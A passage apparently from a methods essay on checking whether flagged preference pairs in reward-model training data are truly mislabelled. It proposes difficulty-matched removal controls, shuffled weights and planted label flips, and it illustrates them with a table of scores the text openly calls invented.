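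If removing the flagged pairs improves training more than removing random pairs, the flags carry some information, but it may not be about errors. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for the preferences of particular countries. Its selected pairs gave better results than random subsets of the same size, averaged over three draws. But the method selects pairs that diverge from the global consensus, so a search for errors with a global reward model would flag many of the pairs that helped.

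Dropping difficult pairs can improve training even when their labels are right, so a second control has to match the flagged pairs in difficulty. For each flagged pair, the developer removes an unflagged pair with a similar type of prompt, similar lengths and a similar gap between outside ratings. The scores below are invented.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 60.0 |
| Without 1,000 random pairs | 60.5 |
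| Without 1,000 unflagged pairs of matching difficulty | 62.0 |
| Without the 1,000 flagged pairs | 62.5 |

Dropping the flagged pairs seems to add 2.5 points, but at most 0.5 of that gain can come from removing wrong labels. Even that 0.5 might come from dropping a minority's preferences that the judge doesn't share.

Methods such as RW-DPO reweight pairs instead of removing them, so the equivalent control is to shuffle the weights, first among all pairs and then only among pairs of similar difficulty. The total correction stays the same, but it no longer depends on which labels the policy contradicts. If the win rate hardly changes, the gain came from the reweighting itself.

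Planted errors allow a more direct check. A researcher who has flipped 10% of the labels can pick three equally difficult sets of 1,000 pairs, with 10%, 50% and 90% of the pairs flipped, and train a model with each set removed in turn. If the score rises steadily with the share of flipped pairs removed, a gain in that setup is informative about precision. If the score stays flat, it cannot distinguish good flags from bad ones.
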